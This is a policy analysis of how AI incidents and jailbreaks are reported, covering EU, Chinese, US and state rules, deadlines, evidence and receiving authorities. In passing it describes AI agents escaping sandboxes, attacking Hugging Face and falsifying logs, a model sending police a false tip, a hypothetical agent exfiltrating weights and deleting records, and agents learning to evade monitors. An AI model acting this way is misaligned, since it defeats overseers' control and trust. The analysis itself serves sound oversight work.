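Public vulnerability databases cover AI only partly. In November 2024, MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme, added prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads, as in EchoLeak) to its list of software weaknesses. CVE entries cover AI products and the software that runs models, but seldom jailbreaks of the models themselves. A volunteer project, the AI Vulnerability Database, records such failures, but companies' security tools do not check it automatically as they check CVE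 entries. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2024 would have required the US standards agency to bring AI vulnerabilities into the national database, but neither passed.

CVE numbers also suit weaknesses in products that many people use. The configuration error behind Anthropic's three test incidents was different because nobody else could have installed a patch for it, though other developers might have made the same error. A database of product flaws would have no obvious place for such an error.

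### The EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, confirms that the duty is in force and that the online reporting platform opened on the same day. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027, according to Ravia and Hammer's *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (2026).

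A manufacturer makes one submission, which goes to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists three stages: an early warning within 24 hours, a main notification within 72 hours, and a further stage with a 14-day limit, which for a vulnerability starts when a fix or workaround becomes available. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations that look after open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop a product.

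The Act has no general exemption for AI. It covers software products and any remote computing they need to function. It probably covers a chatbot's phone app and the servers behind it, but a chatbot that people use only through a website is more likely to count as a service outside the Act.

It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EchoLeak easily fits that definition. A jailbreak that produces malware fits less well, because the malware harms somebody else's computer and leaves the chatbot working normally.

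The duty also applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A jailbreak that a researcher found and reported privately would not qualify. Companies may report such weaknesses and near misses voluntarily.

Autonomous agents complicate the definition further. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in another company's server software on their way to Hugging Face. If agents did the same today, the software's maker would have to decide whether an agent that nobody had told to attack was a "malicious actor", a term presumably meant for people.

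While the EU was negotiating the Act, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that it would give dozens of government agencies a live list of unpatched flaws. They feared that spies would misuse the list or hackers would steal it. The final Act lets a national response team delay passing on a notification on cybersecurity grounds, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that the European Commission specified the conditions in December 2025. A delay means fewer agencies see a dangerous report early, though the team that received it still has it. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws probably protects more, since at least one attacker already knows about any flaw that companies must report. The duty has applied for under three months, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

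### China's 48-hour rule

China has gone much further. Under a regulation in force since 1 September 2021, makers of network products must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, even if no one has exploited them. The regulation also forbids people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. It covers hardware and software but does not specify whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

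In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported Log4Shell promptly. Alibaba did not make Log4j, the software containing the flaw, so the duty on makers did not clearly apply. Its engineer had followed coordinated disclosure practice by telling the people who could fix the flaw.

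Evidence suggests that the Chinese state uses some of the reports it receives for hacking. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with the national computer emergency response centre. The centre's partners include a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China had used more flaws that were previously unknown during the rule's first full year, and that the rule was a likely reason.

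Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2017 that a Chinese vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security was slower to publish flaws that hackers could use. The company later found that its operators had changed more than 200 publication dates in the database, which hid the delays.

None of this ties a particular attack to a report that a company had to file. Chinese hackers may have become more skilled, and they often target Microsoft's products. But reports can pass from the industry ministry to the intelligence service, which has an obvious reason to use flaws it learns about before they are patched, and it would be surprising if it never did.

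Democratic governments face the same temptation. The United States has an internal procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its agencies find or keep them for spying. Fortune (2016) reported one researcher's estimate that the National Security Agency (NSA) was holding dozens of flaws, far fewer than most of his audience had guessed. Even a few flaws can do great damage. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after learning that somebody might have stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the tool leaked publicly in April. Many computers still lacked the patch in May, so criminals were able to use the tool to spread WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

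The main American channel for reporting software flaws is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to collect software vulnerabilities, check them and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) has since launched it as Gold Eagle and says it has begun receiving vulnerabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury to consult the NSA's director, among others, in forming the clearinghouse. It sets no limit on how agencies may use the flaws they learn about. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the scheme's success depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find. A firm rule against offensive use of those flaws would be one way to earn that trust.

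A government's interest in an AI weakness depends on what the weakness allows. American agencies may have little reason to hoard jailbreaks of American models, because they can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. A foreign intelligence service can't, so it would value a jailbreak more. A flaw like EchoLeak would appeal to almost any intelligence service because it exposes a target's private files.

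### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a reported jailbreak before there was agreement on how serious it was. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

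According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, as coordinated disclosure requires. But on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

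The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's account of what officials told it mostly matches the press reports. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the government's concern, and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

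However, the same statement says that Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. The company therefore seems to have known what the jailbreak was. It had neither confirmation that this was the weakness officials had in mind nor a written explanation of why they considered it so dangerous.

Officials dispute that Anthropic had so little warning. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Business Recorder. Both accounts may be true if the morning's conversations were long but vague.

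They also disagreed about severity. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration, which would put the jailbreak at or near 0 on Anthropic's own draft scale. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities, but they have not published evidence that outsiders could check. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive.

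The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier. A few days earlier, when officials cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations, Fortune (2026) wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy them. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It also supports the government's power to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

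Officials were right to take the report seriously, since Anthropic had said that models of this class could be dangerous. But if they wanted the weakness fixed, they had every reason to send the developer the technique and their reasoning at once. The episode also gives developers a reason to fear reporting. Every model has some narrow jailbreaks, and if an authority can take a model off the market over one of them, a company that must report every one it finds will be tempted not to look.

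### Every weakness, or only some

The number of reports is a strong argument against requiring companies to report every weakness. The CVE programme published about 40,000 software flaws in 2024, while the US government added fewer than 200 to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited. For ordinary software, limiting the duty to exploited flaws removes most reports but keeps the urgent ones.

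That filter would work less well for jailbreaks. Attacking a software flaw usually takes some skill, but anyone can copy a prompt into a chatbot, and people start trying to get round a new model's safeguards as soon as it comes out. Many trivial jailbreaks would therefore count as exploited within days. A universal jailbreak known only to a careful researcher would not count, although officials would have good reason to want to know about it before criminals found it. Developers also can't see how people use models downloaded to their own computers, so they may never learn that someone has exploited a weakness in one.

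A complete collection of unfixed weaknesses would be dangerous if it were stolen. In January 2024, hackers got into a system that the US cybersecurity agency CISA used to hold security information about chemical plants. A stolen file of working jailbreaks could be worse than a stolen list of software flaws, because developers might have no quick fix for many of the jailbreaks. An authority usually needs to know that a weakness exists, how serious it is and which models have it, but it rarely needs the exact prompt.

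Severity is therefore a better trigger for reporting jailbreaks than exploitation alone. A workable rule might require developers to promptly report any universal jailbreak for a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons, even if only their own testers knew of it. The rule could also cover any jailbreak used to cause serious harm and any flaw that let agents out of a test environment. Minor jailbreaks could appear as totals in the summaries that large developers already send to California. Weaknesses in ordinary software could stay under the existing procedure, with the EU's reporting duty as a backstop once somebody exploits them.

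Such a rule would still need someone other than the developer to settle borderline cases, and it would miss weaknesses that looked minor when the developer found them. The note that an OpenAI agent left on an internal server in May 2026 might have seemed minor. Requiring developers to report every weakness would in theory catch more of them, but an official reading thousands of similar reports could easily have overlooked the note too.

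## What a report contains and when it is due

Once a developer has decided that an event is reportable, it has to send the authority an account of it by a deadline. The required account can be a few sentences or a report of a full investigation. The deadline can be from one to 15 days, and it isn't always clear when that period starts.

### Short and full reports

Suppose that in 2027 a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its internal software. The agent copies its own model's weights to a rented server outside the company, then deletes the log entries that recorded the transfer. The model is already on sale in Europe, and the company's lawyers conclude that it must report the event under every law that might apply.

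California's SB 53, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, lists four things that the state's reporting form must cover. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same list. The company could probably satisfy both laws by sending this:

- **Date:** 1 March 2027.
- **Why the incident qualifies:** The model deceived us to subvert our monitoring, outside any test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.
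- **Short, plain statement:** An agent copied a model's weights to an outside server and deleted the records of the transfer. We have shut the agent down.
- **Internal use of a frontier model:** Yes.

An official reading this would not know which model was involved, whether the copy was running, or how the agent got past the company's network controls. The state offices may be able to add questions to the form, but neither law clearly requires developers to answer them.

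A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must explain far more. The Future of Life Institute lists the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause, the underlying failure that made the event possible. Kodama and Chen add any patterns the company noticed while monitoring the model after release. In the invented incident, the company might have to disclose that engineers had left the agent a password from an earlier job, that the network filter let large uploads through, and that the agent had tried smaller uploads the week before. Another developer could check its own systems for each of these.

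One of the federal bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), falls between the two. The developer would have to report what happened, when it discovered the event, any known or suspected causes, such as a failed safeguard, and any implications for national security or public safety. It would have to provide these details only "to the extent known" when it reports.

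Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach left open. To gauge how alarming the agents' behaviour was, they asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and how far their safeguards differed from those on public models. They also asked how quickly OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen anything similar before, and what protections it would put in place before it restarted testing. A report with California's four fields would have answered almost none of these questions. OpenAI and the outside investigators answered several of them in August, including whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before, but no American law required them to.

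Arnold and Llerena would accept a short report form if the duty to report were broad. The state laws combine a short form with a very narrow definition of what must be reported, so officials will receive few reports, each with little information.

Free-text statements are also hard to compare. One company might describe the invented incident as a data theft and another as an escape. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposed a standard template to prevent this, with set fields such as the type of incident. The template was designed for compulsory reports, but Dixon and Frase wanted voluntary and citizen reports to draw on it too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and the recommendations included common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response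 and Security Gaps*.

NIST also helped write the voluntary practices for control incidents that three federal agencies published in October. The agencies advise developers who report voluntarily to concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This is good advice for compulsory reports too, because whoever is trying to shut down the rented server needs its name, but the agent's reason for using it is relevant to every developer.

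### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose the company discovers the incident at noon on day 0 and recognises at once that it is reportable. The table shows when its first report would be due, assuming every period runs from that moment. The table also includes the AI Incident Reporting Act, as if Congress had passed it.

| Due by | Law or code | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | California and New York | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
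| Day 2 | EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Day 3 | New York | Any critical safety incident |
| Day 5 | EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights |
| Day 7 | AI Incident Reporting Act | Any event the bill makes reportable |
| Day 10 | EU Code | A death |
| Day 15 | EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
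| Day 15 | California | Any critical safety incident |

Neither Arnold and Llerena nor Kodama and Chen give a deadline for Illinois, so the table leaves it out.

If nobody is in immediate danger, the company reports to New York on day 3, the EU on day 5, the Commerce Department on day 7 and California on day 15. It must then update the EU at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by day 33. If it resolves the incident on day 40, its final report to the EU is due by day 100.

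The New York deadline is short but easy to meet, because the company has to write only a few sentences and can send the same ones to California. The EU deadline is harder, because the engineers who understand the incident best have to help write a much longer document, and on day 5 they will probably still be looking for copies of the weights.

The EU allows twice as long to report a death as to report a cybersecurity breach, presumably because it is harder to establish that a model caused a death than that somebody broke into a computer. A stolen model can also do more damage with each day that passes.

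The deadlines can conflict when the company learns something new. Suppose it discovers on day 8 that criminals have used the copied model to shut down a water company's control system. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure, counted from day 0, has already passed. Starting a new two-day period on day 8 would be sensible, but a cautious company would telephone the authority at once rather than rely on that reading. If the shutdown also puts lives at risk, the company has 24 hours from discovering the danger, until day 9, to warn the police or another suitable authority in the United States.

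A federal law might not simplify reporting. California and New York can both accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The bill's seven-day deadline would easily meet California's standard on timing, but it is more than twice as long as New York's 72 hours, so New York could refuse to accept it. Even if New York agreed, the developer would have to send the state a copy of each federal report.

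### What starts the clock

The delay between an incident and a report has three parts: the time the developer takes to notice the incident, the time it takes to decide that the incident is reportable, and the time the law then allows to file the report. Legislators tend to argue about the legal period, which may be the shortest.

Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The tip was almost certainly not a critical safety incident. If it had been, and Anthropic had reported it at the deadline, the report would have arrived 87 days after the event under California's 15-day limit and 75 days after it under New York's 72-hour limit, a reduction of only 14%. The same article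 reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

The time a company spends deciding whether an event must be reported may or may not count towards the deadline. California allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean the day the company saw the event or the day it concluded that the event met the definition. Suppose the lawyers in the invented case had needed until day 12 to agree that the deleted log entries showed increased catastrophic risk. The report would be due on day 15 under the first reading and day 27 under the second.

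New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer either determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. If its engineers had enough facts for a reasonable belief on day 1, the report would be due on day 4, even if its lawyers were still debating whether an incident had occurred. A company might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later date, but that reading would leave the reasonable-belief clause with very little effect. The federal bill's seven-day period similarly starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred.

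Now suppose the company's monitoring software had recorded the transfer three weeks before day 0, and nobody had read the alert. In ordinary language, the company had not discovered anything. "Discovering", "learning" and "knows" all describe awareness, and none of the three deadlines also runs from when the developer should have known. A court might still treat the alert as the company's knowledge, especially if staff had deliberately ignored it. But the company would have a reasonable argument that its reporting period had not started, while a competitor that read its alerts every morning would have had to report three weeks earlier.

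Starting the reporting deadline at every alert would be impractical. Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 agent runs a month, of which ten contain a real control incident. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, the company receives about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Staff rushing to clear all of them within 72 hours would probably examine each one badly.

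A better rule might treat a high-severity alert as discovered after 48 hours, whether or not anyone has read it. This would give companies a reason to employ enough people to read the serious alerts, but also a reason to classify fewer alerts as serious, so the authority would need to see how they set the levels. There is some precedent for starting the reporting period before a company has confirmed the facts, since American car companies must count an unverified allegation in a news story as notice of a crash.

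The law should also say whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If that had been reportable, and the team's knowledge had counted as the company's, a 15-day period would have ended by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. If the law had first required a senior security manager to understand what was happening, the period might not have started until July.

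### Reporting in stages

A single deadline cannot suit everything an authority wants to know. In the invented incident, the company knows on day 0 that the agent sent out the weights and where it sent them. It might take until day 5 to find out which password the agent used, and another month to find out whether something in its training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. Officials trying to shut down the server can do without those later findings, but they need the first facts immediately, because the weights would have spread by the time the company could explain the incident properly. If the whole report were due immediately, the company would have to guess at the cause.

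The usual approach is to require a short notice first and a fuller account later. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give developers 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate emergency containment. The agency would investigate afterwards, with legal power to obtain the information it needed.

The 24-hour limit makes sense only if the agency can do something useful on the first day. If nobody there could help take down a server, the company would lose little by reporting on day 3.

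The EU Code requires follow-up reports, and the federal bill would too. The bill would make developers send new information as they learned it, and would require the Commerce Department to write rules that let them report on time with incomplete facts. California and New York make updates optional, providing only that a developer "may file an amended report". After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive was wrong. Had the breach been reportable to California, OpenAI could have filed that explanation and never corrected it.

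A weakness of staged reporting is that a company can file an almost empty notice and then take its time. The EU's 60-day limit for the final report starts only when the incident is resolved, so the company in the example might never owe one if it could never be sure that it had found every copy of the weights. The updates due every four weeks would keep some pressure on it, but a company with little to report could file much the same update each time. Requiring a full account by a fixed date, whether or not the incident is resolved, would be a simple improvement.

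### Evidence that makes a report checkable

Nobody outside the company can check a report unless the company has kept the records behind it. For an incident involving an agent, four kinds of record matter most:

- **Agent logs** show what the agent did and in what order. They should include its written reasoning and the actions that the system blocked, since an agent that succeeded once may have failed at the same thing 40 times before.
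- **The model version** lets an investigator test the model that misbehaved. Developers keep training their models, so the current version may behave differently.
- **The environment** includes the sandbox's settings, the network rules and any passwords within the agent's reach. Without it, nobody can judge how hard the escape was.
- **The prompts and incentives** show what the agent had been told to do and how the company scored its work. An investigator needs them to establish that nobody had instructed it to do what it did.

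According to the National Law Review, the federal practices published in October advise developers to preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions, to the extent an investigation needs them. Under the practices, the logs should carry time stamps, resist tampering and allow someone to reconstruct the agent's reasoning. The practices also advise developers to check their repairs by replaying the incident against the strengthened controls, which requires a record of what the agent did.

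Agents may falsify these records, as OpenAI's agents did with parts of their activity logs. Under the federal practices, developers should therefore keep monitoring systems and logs where agents cannot reach them, and have people verify the key facts. The Mitiga executive gives similar advice to companies that agents might attack. He would check an agent's account of its own behaviour against logs kept by the systems it acted on. In the invented incident, the agent deleted the company's record of the transfer, but the owner of the rented server would probably still have a record of it.

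Rerunning the model is a poor substitute for good logs. ExecutiveGov notes that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 replays will show no misbehavior (0.99¹⁰⁰). An investigator would need about 300 replays without misbehavior to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

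Developers also need to keep records before they know anything has happened. If a company had deleted its agent logs after 30 days, the relevant ones would have been gone when it discovered a false police tip on day 72. Signatories of the EU Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that does not obviously cover routine logs from before anyone noticed a problem. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws contain no rule on preserving evidence. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department demand a developer's records, but it does not itself specify which records developers must keep.

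GovAI wants the law to specify the data that developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it. Hugging Face had detailed evidence of the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible.

The main objection to keeping everything is privacy. Participants at NIST's workshop noted that prompts, outputs and records of tool use may contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk. Agents under test usually handle less sensitive customer information than a public chatbot, so a strict rule could begin with training and evaluation. A company could also keep the logs itself and send the authority only a hash of them, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash would expose later tampering without revealing anyone's prompts, though it couldn't show that the original logs were accurate.

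More detailed standards may take a while. NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including for incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its incident response guide and may also update its log management guidance, but has set no deadlines. In the meantime, the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

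Companies should also record why they decided not to report something. RadarFirst, a software vendor, advises companies preparing for the FRONTIER Act, another of the federal bills, to document their reasons for each decision about an incident. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. A record of their reasons would help an investigator tell whether they had misunderstood the evidence or had never received it.

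## What the receiving authority does with a report

Suppose the developer whose agent copied a model's weights to a rented server sends California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services the four short answers that SB 53 requires, and the copy still exists. What an official there can do about it depends on the office's skills and legal powers. These differ widely among the bodies that might receive such a report.

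### From receipt to published totals

The office first has to keep the report safe. Even a short report reveals that a company has lost control of a model, and a fuller one might describe an unpatched vulnerability in its network. SB 53 requires the office to restrict reports about internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". The office would also be wise to leave the most dangerous details, such as working attack code, with the developer until an investigator needs them.

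The office should also check who sent the report. California's reporting channel is open to the public, and in July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing, so officials can't assume a person wrote every report. Calling the company would confirm who sent the report in most cases.

Officials then have to judge how serious the incident is, without an agreed scale for control incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), the voluntary federal guidance of 16 October, advises developers to set their own severity criteria and lists severity scores as an area for future work. It suggests that severity depends on what the agent did and how far it affected systems inside or outside the company. On the first day, though, whether the danger is still growing may matter more. Somebody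 could already be running the copied weights, so officials should handle this report before one about a more damaging incident that is over.

Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An authority that asks for some reports within 24 hours therefore needs somebody on duty at weekends to handle them.

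The official should also look for earlier, possibly related reports. Eighty reports make 3,160 possible pairs, and a thousand make nearly half a million, so the official can't rely on memory. CISA has the same problem with ordinary cyberattacks. Its updated reporting form has fewer duplicate questions and helps analysts decide which reports to handle first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026).

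In the example, the most useful missing fact is the address of the rented server. SB 53 requires the office to review the report, but its reporting rules give the office no express power to demand answers. Most companies would probably give the address if an official telephoned, but they would be less forthcoming if asked whether anyone had ignored an alert three weeks earlier. The EU's AI Office does have an express power under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it require documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. A provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

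California's office and attorney general may each send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include other developers or affected parties, so the office could send the report to the FBI but has no clear authority to send it to the company that owns the rented server.

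California's reporting rules don't require the office to find out whether the developer has fixed the problem. An official who wanted to check could start with the records the October practices advise developers to make before they restart their agents. According to National Law Review, these records include an after-action report and a written account of the remaining risk the company has accepted.

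The practices also advise developers to avoid repairs that make future misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises an agent during training each time a monitor catches it deleting logs, the agent may learn to delete them in ways the monitor misses. An official without technical training would struggle to tell that result from a genuine repair.

From 1 January 2027, California's office must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The first report may be nearly empty, since no known breakout of 2026 clearly met the state's definition of such an incident.

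Anonymity is also hard to preserve among so few companies. If the office wrote that one developer had lost a model's weights, journalists would have only a few companies to investigate. The office could combine several years of data, but then the public would learn of trends late. It could easily add the number of reports it judged to be below the threshold, which would not identify anyone. A high number would suggest that the definition was too narrow.

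### Outside investigations

An authority sometimes needs to find out more than the developer knows or wants to admit, and this may require the developer's own records. The three investigators from METR and Redwood who examined the July breach of Hugging Face evidently had access to records that only OpenAI held, since they could count the agents on the message board, spot the faked activity logs and work out the agents' motive. Hugging Face's engineers could establish much of what the agents had done on its servers, but had no comparable way to learn why.

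OpenAI limited the inquiry to 7–13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June. The investigators therefore could not judge why the company had missed its chances to prevent the attack. The limit also made it hard to trace the agents' behaviour back to their training, which METR thinks a full investigation should do. GovAI calls the investigations of this and similar incidents "limited, voluntary" and says their scope left important questions unanswered.

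GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require one even for a reportable incident. If investigations were compulsory, the authority could choose the investigators, set the period they examine and decide what to publish. OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate, but while investigations are voluntary, a company with more to hide could choose a friendlier investigator or a shorter period, or refuse.

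The work is manageable, though the amount depends heavily on the scope. METR and Redwood published their analysis 37 days after OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role. If the three authors worked on it full-time for all 37 days, it took about 16 weeks of one person's work, excluding help from others. Ten inquiries of this size would take 160 weeks, or a year's work for three or four investigators. But the period from the agents' first note on 12 May to the end of the attack was nine times as long as the one METR and Redwood examined. If the work grew in proportion, one full inquiry would occupy three people for a year. It would probably grow more slowly, since the investigators would already know the systems, but an authority with a staff of five could not do many.

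Finding suitable staff is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Few people outside the developers can reconstruct what a thousand agents did, and some of those people depend on developers for access to models. Borrowing staff from one developer to investigate another would raise worries about trade secrets.

Investigators may also need records from companies other than the developer. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop noted that cloud providers, resellers and other vendors may control technical records. They also recommended contracts with audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. Such contracts would be little help with the rented server in the example, because the agent presumably rented it. Investigators would need a legal power to obtain the server owner's records.

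A company's own investigation may be less useful to an authority if a lawyer directs it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review recommend this arrangement where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is normal advice, but an official who relied on the company's internal report might then receive only a carefully edited version. The company could not withhold an independent investigator's account in this way.

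In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which would create a permanent five-member body to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would have no regulatory role. American aviation similarly separates investigating accidents from punishing airlines. A separate body would be free to criticise the regulator as well as the developer. Like the other federal bills, this one will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

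Auditors already inside a company could start work sooner. They would also help with evidence, because they would know which logs existed before anything went wrong. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials remain able to check compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk. But an auditor hired and paid by the company is less independent than an investigator appointed by the authority, and might have to investigate a failure that they had missed themselves.

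### Choosing the authority

The table compares six possible recipients as of early December 2026. New York's office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and NIST's AI centre belongs to the US Commerce Department.

| Authority | Technical strength | Power over AI developers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Disasters and ordinary cybersecurity | Receives compulsory reports | Answers to the governor |
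| New York's new office | Supervision of financial companies | Receives compulsory reports from 1 January 2027 | Part of a state regulator |
| NIST's AI centre | Tests of frontier models and safeguards | None of its own | Part of a department that also promotes American business |
| CISA | Cyberattacks across many industries | Little until its reporting rule takes effect | Part of the Department of Homeland Security |
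| NSA | Hacking, and defence against it | None of its own | An intelligence agency with uses for unpatched flaws |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, with help from outside experts | Can demand information, test models and order changes | Part of the European Commission |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It could commission the kind of investigation that GovAI wants, though it has no duty to. Its powers may not cover some of the most dangerous tests because of the exemption for research before release.

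Article 78 of the EU's AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, but it allows them to share information with national authorities and issue warnings. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects it, so a report could reach a French regulator much more easily than a Californian one.

California offers stronger secrecy than most of the federal options because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. New York's law follows California's closely in other respects, so its rules on secrecy and sharing may well be similar. New York's office has a practical advantage because the Department of Financial Services has required many financial companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017. The department therefore has experience with hurried first notices, though it will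 have to learn about AI agents.

At the federal level, NIST's centre has the most relevant expertise. ExecutiveGov says that the October practices draw on its experience running secure tests of frontier models. But companies report to the centre voluntarily, and it cannot compel anyone to answer questions. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, so NIST could withhold much of a report from the public. It might have to defend that decision request by request, whereas SB 53 exempts every incident report.

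The House's AI Incident Reporting Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both send compulsory reports to the Commerce Department. This would combine NIST's technical skill with legal power, but developers may worry because the same department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A company that told NIST's centre about a jailbreak would be telling a department that can force a model off the market. Limiting what the centre may pass to the rest of the department would reduce this worry. The rule would need exceptions for immediate danger, though, and companies would worry about how officials used them.

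CISA is good at linking incidents and warning other targets. Once its delayed rule on critical infrastructure takes effect, it will be able to subpoena organisations that fail to report covered incidents. The law behind the rule keeps reports out of public records and lets CISA share them with other federal agencies for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing a death. But the rule covers victims of cyberattacks, and a model that deceives its developer without breaking into anything is outside CISA's usual work.

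The NSA probably understands hacking better than any other candidate for receiving reports, and it can handle classified evidence. But it also has good reasons to keep what it learns secret, and a 1959 law lets it refuse to disclose information about its activities, so developers and the public would have little chance of finding out whether it had used a reported flaw for spying. It would be safer for another authority to receive the reports and consult the NSA when necessary, sharing attack code only if the question required it.

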